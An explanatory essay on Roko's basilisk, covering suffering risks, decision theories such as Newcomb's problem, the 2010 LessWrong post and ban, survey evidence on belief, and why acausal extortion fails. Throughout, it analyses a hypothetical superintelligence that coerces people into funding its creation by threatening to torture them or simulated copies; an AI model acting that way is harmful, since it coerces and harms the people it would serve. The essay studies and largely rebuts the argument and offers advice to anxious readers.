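# Acausal blackmail, Roko's basilisk and the limits of reasoning about suffering risks

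## Suffering risks, expected value and decisions without causal contact

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligent AI that tortures people, or simulated copies of them, because they knew it might one day exist and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted the idea in 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It is named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance because, according to the argument, merely considering the AI exposes a person to punishment.

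Nearly everyone who has examined the argument rejects it. The main objection, recorded in LessWrong's own wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, is that once the AI exists, torturing people for their past decisions would use resources and gain it nothing, so it would have no reason to do it. The argument's failure is interesting because Roko built it from ideas that are taken seriously. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over whether a choice can matter through someone else's prediction of it, and insurers and engineers routinely weigh harms by their probability. The threat also draws on the serious worry that the future could contain suffering on an enormous scale.

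### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. Max Daniel introduced the idea to a general audience in a 2017 talk, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in writing as *S-risks*. He compared risks by scope and severity. Scope is the number of beings affected, from one person up to all sentient life in the universe, and severity is how bad the event would be for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but tiny in scope. Torture for the rest of one person's life has the same scope and is arguably worse. Daniel also rates factory farming as more severe than death, since many people think a hen in a battery cage would be better off never having lived. S-risks are about as severe as factory farming and vastly larger in scope.

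S-risks overlap with existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, gives examples of each occurring without the other. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe with no suffering in it. A thriving civilisation whose computers ran on vast numbers of suffering subprograms would involve suffering on a huge scale without an existential catastrophe. An uncontrolled AI could bring about both.

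Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by cause:

- **Agential** s-risks come from someone who inflicts suffering on purpose. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology is an example.
- **Incidental** s-risks are by-products of some other aim. An AI might run huge numbers of simulations to predict how other agents will behave, and the simulated beings might suffer.
- **Natural** s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. Wild animals might be starving, sick and hunted on a great many planets.

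This scheme classifies suffering by who brought it about. If humans carried wildlife to those planets, the same suffering would count as incidental. Factory farming is a current example of incidental suffering, because the animals' misery is an unintended side effect of the cheapest way to produce meat. Baumann does not count it as an s-risk, though, because its scope is not astronomical.

The basilisk's punishments would be agential, and they would amount to an s-risk only if the AI punished an enormous number of people or copies. Most scenarios that worry researchers are more ordinary. A mundane s-risk would arise from causes already known to produce mass suffering, such as neglect, exploitation, cruelty or war. Daniel thinks s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, but that claim needs its own evidence.

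### Suffering-focused ethics

Almost any moral view counts preventing such an outcome as good, but people disagree about how much else to give up for it. Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. Knutsson and Vinding, who wrote an introduction to these views, treat membership in the family as a matter of degree.

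Some people give suffering extra weight but still think that enough happiness can always outweigh it. Someone who weights suffering tenfold, for instance, thinks it takes more than ten units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering. EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* classes such positions as "weak" versions of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is chiefly or wholly about minimising suffering.

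Other people hold lexical views, on which no amount of good outweighs extreme suffering. The word comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Likewise, one compares two outcomes by their suffering and looks at happiness only to break a tie. A milder variant applies this rule only to suffering beyond some threshold. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument from intuitively plausible principles that there is a depth of suffering for which no amount of well-being can compensate.

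Knutsson and Vinding quote an objection from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who finds it absurd that strict negative utilitarians must prefer an empty world to one with billions of ecstatic people and a single brief toothache. A threshold view avoids this problem because toothaches fall below the threshold, but its defenders must explain why suffering just above the threshold differs so completely from suffering just below it.

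Some suffering-focused views do not add up outcomes. Knutsson and Vinding cite Ohlsson, who in 1979 proposed an absolute ban on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if it means that someone else dies or suffers unbearably.

### Expected value

Expected value is the standard tool for evaluating acts whose results are uncertain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

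Suppose a charity can pay for a treatment that is certain to spare 5 people a painful illness. It could instead spend the same money on research that has a 1 in 100 chance of sparing 1,000 people, and otherwise spares nobody. The treatment has an expected value of 5 people spared. The research has a higher expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 people spared.

If the research instead had a 1 in 100 million chance of sparing a billion people, its expected value would still be 10. Many people who accepted the first result hesitate to accept this one. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough benefit above any certain modest good.

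Another difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use in the sum. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass his exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. He ignores the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. The probabilities have to depend on the act. But an act can be linked to an outcome either by causing it or by being evidence for it. The two links usually occur together, except in strange cases.

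### Newcomb's problem

The best-known such case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Someone faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already guessed her choice, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the guess was that she would take only that box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty.

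| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory recommends the act one would most like to learn one had done. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

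Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the opaque box. If that box contains $1,000,000 with probability *q*, taking it alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so causal decision theory recommends taking both.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that anyone standing in front of the boxes does better by taking the extra thousand. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of philosophers favored one box and 39% favored two. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favored two. Neal (2026), who sides with the causal theorists, concedes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years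 of debate have produced no consensus.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The version that matters here has an exact copy of the chooser as the other player. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs, with the chooser's own winnings in each cell:

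| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two are the same problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. A causal decision theorist defects, as Lewis himself would, because their choice can't affect the copy in the other room and defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons identically and also defects, so each gets $1,000.

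An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy is cooperating too. If *p* is the probability that the two choose alike, the expected value of cooperating is *p* × $1,000,000, and that of defecting is *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000. Cooperating has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above 0.5005, the threshold Lewis derived, so even a poor copy is enough if it matches her choice slightly more often than a coin toss would.

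Logical decision theories also recommend cooperating, but for a different reason. Under these theories, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Logical decision theories include Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed. Yudkowsky and Soares set out another version, functional decision theory, in 2017, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it in a philosophy journal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If the chooser and her copy are running the same procedure on the same inputs, they will either both cooperate or both defect, so she picks the million.

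The evidential and logical theories agree so far, but they disagree about an imaginary medical case. Suppose a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In its standard form, evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, and so does functional decision theory, since the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision and does not depend on what that decision turns out to be.

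| Theory | What the chooser looks for | Newcomb's problem | Copy | Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The act with the best effects | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| Evidential | The act that would be the best news | One box | Cooperate | Refrain |
| Logical | The best output for her decision procedure, wherever it is run or predicted | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

For cooperating with an exact copy, the most persuasive case I know of in this literature needs no complete theory.

 

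In his essay *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith imagines two deterministic AI systems, perfect copies with identical inputs, in rooms light-years apart. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. One copy cannot cooperate while the other defects, so Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to include those outcomes when calculating expected value. A causal theorist who is initially 99% sure that the copy will defect values cooperation at $10,000, a 1% chance of $1 million, even though anyone who cooperates will receive the full million. On Lewis's view, a cooperator would still have had $1,000 more by defecting, however certain it is that the copies match.

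Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, explains his doubts about the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The theory requires the chooser to suppose that a mathematical function returns an output other than its actual one. That is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 made 7337, and Schwarz knows of no good account of what would follow from such an impossibility. He adds that cooperation does not require a new theory, because a causal decision theorist would also tell the chooser to cooperate if she cared as much about her copy's fate as about her own.

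Schwarz's objection to impossible suppositions does little to weaken Carlsmith's example, where it is enough to notice that the two machines always match. The objection is stronger when the parties are only similar, because someone then has to work out how far one decision determines the other, and a human and a future superintelligence are very far from being copies.

### Whether a simulated mind could suffer

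If the people the basilisk threatens die before anyone builds it, it can punish only simulated copies of them, so its threat also depends on whether simulated minds can suffer. Many incidental s-risks depend on the same assumption, though the spread of wildlife to other planets does not.

Philosophers dispute whether artificial minds could suffer. Daniel reports that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, but grants that agreement is not universal. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, calls the capacity of digital minds to suffer philosophically controversial. Baumann supports the possibility with a thought experiment in which the neurons of a living brain are replaced, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. If the finished brain feels nothing, it is hard to say when the feeling stopped. This is suggestive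 but proves little, since feeling might fade gradually or depend on the living tissue itself. Baumann accepts that the debate is open and says that moral concern requires only that artificial sentience cannot be ruled out. The doubt still lowers the expected harm, so someone who gives simulated suffering a one-in-two chance of being possible should halve it.

The assumption also matters to decision theory. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If functionalism is right, and mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, that simulation would be conscious and could not tell whether it was the original. Anyone deciding whether to take one box or both might then be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal concludes that even causal decision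 theory would therefore recommend taking one box. The same argument does not give selfish copies a reason to cooperate with each other, because each copy's million still depends on the other's choice.

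## Roko's 2010 argument, the ban and its aftermath

Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010, under the title *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. He was then an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had co-founded the institute, which by 2010 was working on how to build a superintelligence safely. The day before he posted the argument, Roko had written about donors who thought the institute's work was the most important in the world and felt they ought to give it everything. Some had partners who threatened to leave them over the money. His new post proposed a solution for these donors and, in the process, described a threat.

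### The argument

Yudkowsky had proposed that a safe AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. LessWrong's users had also begun to discuss acausal blackmail, a threat meant to work only because the target reasons about what the threatener would do, with no message or causal contact from it. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a long and mostly hostile account on a wiki that criticises fringe beliefs, people at the institute were already talking about something like the basilisk by July 2010. Roko's post put the two ideas together:

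1. A benevolent superintelligence built on humanity's idealised values would want to have existed sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
2. It could reason acausally. Like a player facing her own copy in the prisoner's dilemma, it would treat its decision as linked to the decisions of people who had predicted it.
3. People who expected to be punished for holding back would give more towards its creation. It might therefore have precommitted, or bound itself in advance, to punish everyone who knew about existential risks and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them.
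4. People who have thought about this possibility are the likeliest targets, because a threat can only influence someone who foresees it.

Most of the technical objections concern the third premise, since the punishment would come too late to change what anyone gave.

Roko called the scenario an "ominous possibility" and suggested that even a 1% chance of it mattered. He imagined a future that was pleasant for everyone who had ignored existential risks, but a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to reduce them. Anyone who gave more out of fear would be even more likely to be targeted. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian would commit that kind of injustice.

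Roko proposed escaping the threat by buying a lottery ticket. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favours, everything that could happen does happen in some branch of the universe. If a donor firmly resolves to give any winnings to AI research and then buys a ticket, some version of him wins and donates the money. Roko thought this would fulfil the donor's side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

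### What Roko concluded

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, though people often retell his post as an attempt to frighten readers into funding AI research. One commenter pointed out that threats of torture would sooner make people storm the institute with pitchforks than donate to it. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the institute to change its design to one that could not punish people who work on existential risk.

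Both versions start from the claim that such an AI, if it existed, would punish people who had held back. Someone who thinks the AI is inevitable might decide to help build it, while someone who thinks people can still prevent it has a strong reason to try. RationalWiki opens with the first version, which it compares to Pascal's wager, although it also quotes Roko's request for a different design. Reading Roko's post as the first version is an understandable mistake, because much of the post advises donors on how to satisfy the AI.

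Roko's decision to publish the argument is harder to understand. By his fourth premise, everyone who read it became more likely to be targeted. He might have thought the warning was worth the risk if it stopped the institute from building the AI, but he was working there and could have raised the problem internally without exposing anyone else.

### The ban

Yudkowsky replied within a day. He called Roko an idiot and wrote, partly in capitals, that only people who thought about a blackmailing superintelligence in enough detail could give it a motive to carry out its threats. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough to do it, and he was not sure that he did either. He advised ignoring all such threats.

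He then deleted the post and its comments. In a notice that RationalWiki reproduces, he wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He considered this reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". Roko had reported that someone at the institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea.

Roko deleted his other posts and left the site. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500, which he did not consider very small.

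The ban on the subject lasted until October 2015, and moderators periodically deleted comments about it. RationalWiki's editors say that most of these comments were arguments against the basilisk, so the ban kept reassurance from the people who most needed it. One user responded by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time they saw a post censored. The emails were meant to provoke harmful regulation and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

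On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky said he had been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured, promptly posted it on the internet. Yudkowsky said he had never believed Roko's version, because an AI that shared humanity's values would not torture people for failing to help it. But he worried that someone might find a variant that worked, and he saw no reason to leave the post up, since no variant could do its readers any good. He admitted that yelling at Roko had been foolish, and he has called the deletion "a huge mistake".

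His 2010 writing mostly supports this account. His angry comment was about distant superintelligences in general, and in his notice he called the harm to readers reason enough for the deletion. But the word "hopefully" suggests he was not certain the danger was imaginary. He also accused Roko of potentially giving superintelligences more motive to do extremely evil things. He did take the danger seriously, as some readers concluded, but they were wrong to infer that he accepted Roko's argument.

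### How the story spread

The ban drew attention to the post. RationalWiki's editors mentioned the affair in their article on LessWrong, and frightened readers began emailing them for help, so they wrote a separate article. For several years, that article was the main source on the subject. An early contributor had inferred from the deletions that LessWrong's users "really do believe" the argument, and the ban prevented the users from correcting this on their own site.

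In July 2014 Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all of the argument's assumptions, and repeated a friend's remark that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". That November the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, users joked that every other post would now be about it. One user noticed that RationalWiki's page was the top Google result, and suggested that LessWrong publish a page on what its users actually thought. LessWrong published one eleven months later, when it lifted the ban.

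Accounts of the psychological harm became more serious as people repeated them. Roko had written about one person's nightmares. The Observer later reported a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. Yudkowsky did mention psychological damage to "some readers" in his notice, but he did not say how many or what had happened to them.

The anthropologist Beth Singler treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, in which secular commitments take a religious form. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), she traces the argument's debt to older religious reasoning and finds it ironic that it appeared among people who pride themselves on having left religion behind. The resemblance to religion helps explain why the story appeals to journalists, but it does not show how many people believe the argument. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) still describes the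 basilisk as "popular among" rationalists, futurists and effective altruists, but that does not show how many believe it either, because people can enjoy discussing an idea they think is wrong.

### How many people believed it

The best available evidence of what LessWrong readers thought of Roko's argument is a 2016 survey of the site's current and former readers, which drew 3,083 responses. Of the 1,469 people who answered a question about whether the argument was correct, 72% said no, 23% said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5% (75 people) said yes without qualification.

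Even 5% may be too high. A few percent of respondents will agree to almost anything in a survey, and the organiser regretted not including an absurd question to measure this. Eight people called the argument correct after saying they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was. Only about half of those who called it correct thought such arguments were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, as a real believer should. But some believers may have lied or skipped the question to avoid ridicule.

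Many more people had felt uneasy about it. About 21% reported having felt some anxiety about the basilisk, although more than half of these said they worried about everything. A separate question asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about it:

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47% |
| Up to a minute | 535 | 35% |
| An hour | 176 | 12% |
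| A day to a week | 80 | 5% |
| A month or more | 13 | 1% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with the previous ones, since 53% reported at least a few seconds of worry but only 21% reported any anxiety. Many respondents probably counted time spent thinking about the argument as worry. Of the 804 people who had worried at all, 88% had never worried for more than an hour. The respondents were also self-selected, and were unlikely to include anyone who had left the community because of the basilisk.

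The survey also offers some evidence on whether MIRI profited from the fear. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, but so were people who had only worried about the basilisk. The most likely explanation is that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to worry about the basilisk. Those who called the argument correct made up 5% of those answering and gave roughly 5% of the donations reported, though a single false answer about a large donation could change the second figure considerably.

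Other evidence is anecdotal. RationalWiki describes LessWrong users who tried to work out how to erase the traces they had left, so that no future AI could reconstruct them. It also quotes Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the institute, as saying in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. So the argument had some believers, but nothing suggests that belief in it was ever common on LessWrong.

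### Whether to discuss such ideas at all

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. His 2011 typology sorts these hazards by how the information spreads and whom it harms. Several of his categories fit the basilisk:

- An **idea hazard** is a general idea that can do harm even without the details needed to carry it out. Some people worry that discussing threats of torture could give an AI the idea of making them.
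- A **knowing-too-much hazard** arises when having some information makes a person a target. This is the danger that Roko claimed to have found.
- A **psychological reaction hazard** is information that upsets the people who receive it. The nightmares are an example.
- An **attention hazard** arises when someone draws attention to an idea that is already available. Yudkowsky's ban did exactly this.

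Bostrom's definition covers only true information. Yudkowsky applied the same caution to an argument he thought was false, because some variant of it might be true. He reasoned that if an idea can't help anyone, even a small chance of harm is enough reason not to spread it. He also thought that experts should not explain why a hazardous idea fails, in case someone repairs it.

This underestimates the benefits of discussion. If Roko had found a real flaw in a proposed AI design, its designers needed to know. Once the argument was public, people frightened by it needed to hear what was wrong with it. An expert who says an argument fails but refuses to explain why gives them very little reassurance.

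The ban did not stop the argument from spreading. Among survey respondents who said where they had read it, 20% named Roko's post and another 20% named RationalWiki. The rest had found it on LessWrong's wiki, Reddit and elsewhere, or had heard about it from other people.

Suppression may work more often than it appears to, because nobody hears about the cases in which it succeeds. Yudkowsky's attempt was also unusually conspicuous, since he shouted at a well-known contributor in public and then removed a discussion that many people had already seen. A private message might have gone unnoticed. Bostrom advises that the best response to a hazard is often to behave as if it did not exist.

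The same disagreement has recurred over research on s-risks from threats. Some people avoid discussing how an AI might threaten mass suffering to extort concessions, for fear of giving it ideas. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* argues for open discussion, which would bring more people to work on the problem. It argues that conventional threats take fewer resources and are more effective, since a president would laugh at a threat to torture simulated beings but take a threat to identifiable citizens seriously. A superintelligence would also not need to learn about extortion from researchers, because people have threatened each other with eternal torment for thousands of years and drug cartels routinely threaten to torture their victims' families.

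A commenter replied that the decision to publish should not rest with one person. If many people can each release an idea, it will come out as soon as the least cautious of them decides it is safe, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people independently consider publishing something harmful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The commenter recommended talking privately to people who are more worried before publishing, and warned that public debate favours openness because people who oppose publishing are reluctant to spell out their reasons. The author answered that many private conversations had already failed to produce a convincing objection.

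The author is probably right that a superintelligence would think of threats by itself. The discussion *self censoring on ai x risk discussions* adds a comparison with chess, where players often go wrong by defending against imaginary or lesser threats. Keeping quiet can also do harm if it stops people from preparing for real dangers. But these points do not address the possible harm to readers, who may be frightened by the idea even if an AI would already have thought of it.

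Lifeboat Foundation's *Any thoughts about the problem of open discussion of the catastrophic risks?* proposes keeping strategic discussion public while withholding dangerous technical knowledge. Under that rule, people could discuss whether acausal threats work and how to resist them, but could not share instructions for making oneself vulnerable to blackmail. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that nobody on Earth had such instructions.

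Anyone can find Roko's argument in seconds, so staying silent about it now would protect very few people and would make the rebuttals harder to find. Caution makes more sense for a new argument that only a handful of people have seen.

### Distress and the advice given

People still find the basilisk frightening. A LessWrong moderator writes that about once a month a new user arrives worried about it or another form of acausal extortion. Other users used to explain why the threat fails, and the newcomer would respond with a special case the explanation had not covered. The moderator came to think that many of these people were caught in a loop of anxiety that further explanation only prolonged.

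The moderator advises people to stop trying to settle the question and find something else interesting to think about. Sleep, exercise and time with friends may help, and talking in person is likely to be more calming than talking online. The moderator also recommends therapy, or a self-help book on cognitive behavioural therapy for anyone who finds it too hard to get a therapist, and suggests that people with intrusive and persistent thoughts ask a psychiatrist about depression and anxiety. The moderator guesses that one of these conditions is relevant in more than 30% of cases that last longer than a month.

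RationalWiki's editors rely more on argument. They list the many assumptions that must all be true for the threat to work, and point out that nobody has to follow a decision theory that gives terrible results. But they too suggest spending time with people outside LessWrong and seeing a therapist if the anxiety persists. Therapists know how to treat worries that a person already recognises as unreasonable. The editors report that others have worked through the same fear and calmed down.

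No trial has tested this advice. The moderator calls it a set of first guesses and has never watched anyone go from serious worry to being free of it. The moderator does know about a hundred people who take acausal reasoning seriously and live ordinary lives without worrying about extortion, so the ideas need not cause distress. One person who replied to the advice had been thinking about these threats for around ten months, and an essay intended to calm people like them had made the idea a little scarier. Another reader objected that advice about feelings doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

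The monthly figure is also only one moderator's estimate. It leaves out people who worry in silence, and because frightened people who search for the basilisk are likely to end up on LessWrong, it is a poor guide to how common the fear is elsewhere. It also doesn't show that the basilisk made anyone ill. In the 2016 survey, people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were considerably more likely to have felt anxious about it. Autistic people were also more likely to have felt anxious, but by a smaller margin, which counts against the remark that Auerbach repeated. The basilisk may often become a focus for anxiety that people already have.

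The most serious case reported in the press involves Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a small group that the authorities have linked to several killings. The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written on a blog that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her endlessly if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the opposite of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little. The Times report establishes that the idea troubled LaSota, but not that it led to any of the deaths.

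## How a punisher with no causal contact is supposed to have a hold on you

A blackmailer normally tells his victim what he wants. Roko's AI could not, because the people it was trying to influence would have made their choices before anyone built it. It might learn a lot about them from the records they left, but nothing it did could cause them to have chosen differently.

People who think the threat could work without causal contact have described two ways it might. In one, the target predicts what the AI will do and acts on that prediction. In the other, she realises that she may be one of the AI's simulated copies, facing the same choice as the original with the punishment still to come.

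### Alice and Bob

The usual example of the prediction route involves Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that won't run until later. Alice has Bob's full source code and is certain that he will exist one day. She can see from the code that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Bob has never sent her a message, but she now has a reason to leave him the money.

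Whether Bob would behave like this depends on how he makes decisions. If he follows causal decision theory, he won't punish Alice, because the money has either arrived or not by the time he starts running. Punishing her would leave him worse off and could not change what she did. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he may have a reason to punish. Alice predicted him by working through his code, so his decision procedure runs twice, once when she predicts him and once when he decides, and he chooses as if he were setting the output of both runs. If that output is to punish people who don't pay, Alice has foreseen it and has probably paid. A logical decision theorist cooperates with her own copy for much the same reason.

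The example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which Alice is the predictor and Bob is the chooser. Carrying out a punishment is like giving up the extra $1,000, a loss that makes sense only if somebody predicted it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is extremely reliable, whereas the predictor in Roko's argument is a human trying to guess the behaviour of a superintelligence whose code nobody has written yet.

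### What the threat needs

For a threat like Bob's to work on a real person, several things have to be true:

1. The punisher will exist and will have the power to punish.
2. The target models it accurately enough to know what it wants from her and what it will do if she refuses.
3. Its punishment depends on her choice. An AI that tortures everyone gives nobody a reason to obey.
4. She cares about whoever it would hurt.
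5. She would give in, rather than refuse or try to forget about it.

The story of Alice and Bob assumes most of this. In real life, someone may well build a superintelligence, but one that punishes people for their past donations is much less likely. The threat also needs a victim the target cares about, which is easy to overlook. If the target has died by the time the AI exists, it can hurt only other people or a simulated copy of her. She might pity the copy but still not give up all her disposable income to spare it.

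The conditions also depend on one another. An AI that punishes to gain influence has no reason to punish someone who could not have foreseen the punishment, or who would have done the same thing if she had. So if people can't model the AI, it has no reason to threaten them in the first place.

Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. In a recent LessWrong thread about acausal extortion, a user who feared the basilisk thought that their response to it would change the chance of something significant happening by more than 1 in 1,000. Another user's best guess was about 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. The punishment would require, among other things, that enough information about the target's brain survive and that the AI find nothing better to do with its resources. Neither user had any data, and their ten-million-fold disagreement suggests that intuition is a poor guide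 here.

### Why bluffing is cheaper

Human blackmailers sometimes carry out a threat so that their next victim will take them seriously. An AI that only wanted people to create it sooner would have no next victim, because it would already exist by the time it could punish anyone.

Yudkowsky discussed this problem in his 2014 Reddit comment, which the LessWrong moderator Raemon still recommends in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. Yudkowsky began with the usual objection that punishment would come too late to achieve anything. He admitted that this objection would not settle the matter, because the decision theories that recommend cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, including his own, also cast doubt on it.

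Yudkowsky then gave an objection that applies even if those theories are right. The AI would most like people to believe the threat and give in, without using any resources to punish those who don't. It would therefore be tempted to bluff, much as a player in a prisoner's dilemma is tempted to defect. To rule out a bluff, the target would need very detailed knowledge of the AI, which Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had.

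Yudkowsky did not give a formula, but the objection can be reconstructed as one. Let *V* be the value to the AI of the target's compliance, and *c* the value it loses by punishing her. Let *q* be the chance that she complies if the AI really would punish her, and *q* − *d* the chance that she complies if it is bluffing.

A real punisher gains *qV* on average and pays (1 − *q*)*c*, because it has to punish her whenever she fails to comply. A bluffer gains (*q* − *d*)*V* and pays nothing. Punishing is the better policy only if

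*qV* − (1 − *q*)*c* > (*q* − *d*)*V*,

which simplifies to

*dV* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

Suppose compliance is worth 1,000 units to the AI, punishment costs it 10, and the target has a 10% chance of giving in to a real punisher. The results depend on how well she can tell a punisher from a bluffer:

| What the target can tell | Chance she gives in to a bluffer | Punisher's average gain | Bluffer's average gain |
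|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, like Alice | 0% | 91 | 0 |
| A little | 9.5% | 91 | 95 |
| Nothing | 10% | 91 | 100 |

The punisher gains 91 units in every row, but punishing beats bluffing only if *d* is more than 0.9 percentage points. If the target can't tell a punisher from a bluffer, *d* is zero, and the bluffer finishes 9 units ahead even if compliance is worth a trillion units instead of 1,000.

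Alice's case is persuasive because she can read the code. If she is also certain to pay, *q* is 1 and Bob never has to punish anyone, so he loses nothing by making the threat. The basilisk is in a much worse position because most people who hear about it do nothing, and it would have to punish all of them.

It is easy to confuse *q* with *d*, as the LessWrong post *Is acausal extortion possible?* does. It imagines an alien using a superintelligence to threaten people in other branches of the universe. The post points out that humans can't commit to anything with complete certainty, so at least some copies of any person will give in, and the blackmailer will get a positive expected benefit, however small. But this shows only that *q* is above zero. The people who give in because they imagined a threat would also have given in to a bluffer, so the alien can collect that benefit without torturing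 anybody.

The inequality applies only to an AI that punishes in order to influence people. An AI that wanted only revenge could punish people whether or not the inequality held, and complying would not reliably protect them unless the AI targeted only those who had refused.

### Whether a tiny effect would be enough

A commenter on Raemon's post asked why the AI could not reason that torture slightly raises the chance of cooperation. If the AI values being created enough, even a slight rise might justify the resources the torture would use.

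This is the best reply to Yudkowsky's objection, because punishing is worthwhile whenever *d* exceeds (1 − *q*)*c*/*V*. If the punisher values compliance a trillion times as much as the resources punishment uses, a *d* of one in a trillion is enough. The evidential case for cooperating with a copy is similar but less extreme, since it requires a match only slightly better than chance. A superintelligence with the resources of a whole galaxy might need only a tiny fraction of them to run a few simulations, so pointing out that torture wastes resources does not settle the argument.

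In the recent LessWrong thread, someone recalled an earlier argument on the same point, in which a person had asked whether a superintelligence could really push the chance that punishing them was worthwhile below about 1 in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory, answered, "Flatly: yes." The AI would know that the person could not tell whether it would follow through.

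Soares's answer is less overconfident than it sounds, because *d* measures how much the target's behaviour depends on what the AI would actually do, not how frightened she is or how likely she thinks the punishment is. Someone who is completely convinced that the AI will torture her has a *d* of zero if a bluffer would convince her just as well, even after months of worrying. One participant in the thread suggested that a person who had not done anything resembling mathematics about a specific AI design was nowhere near being at risk.

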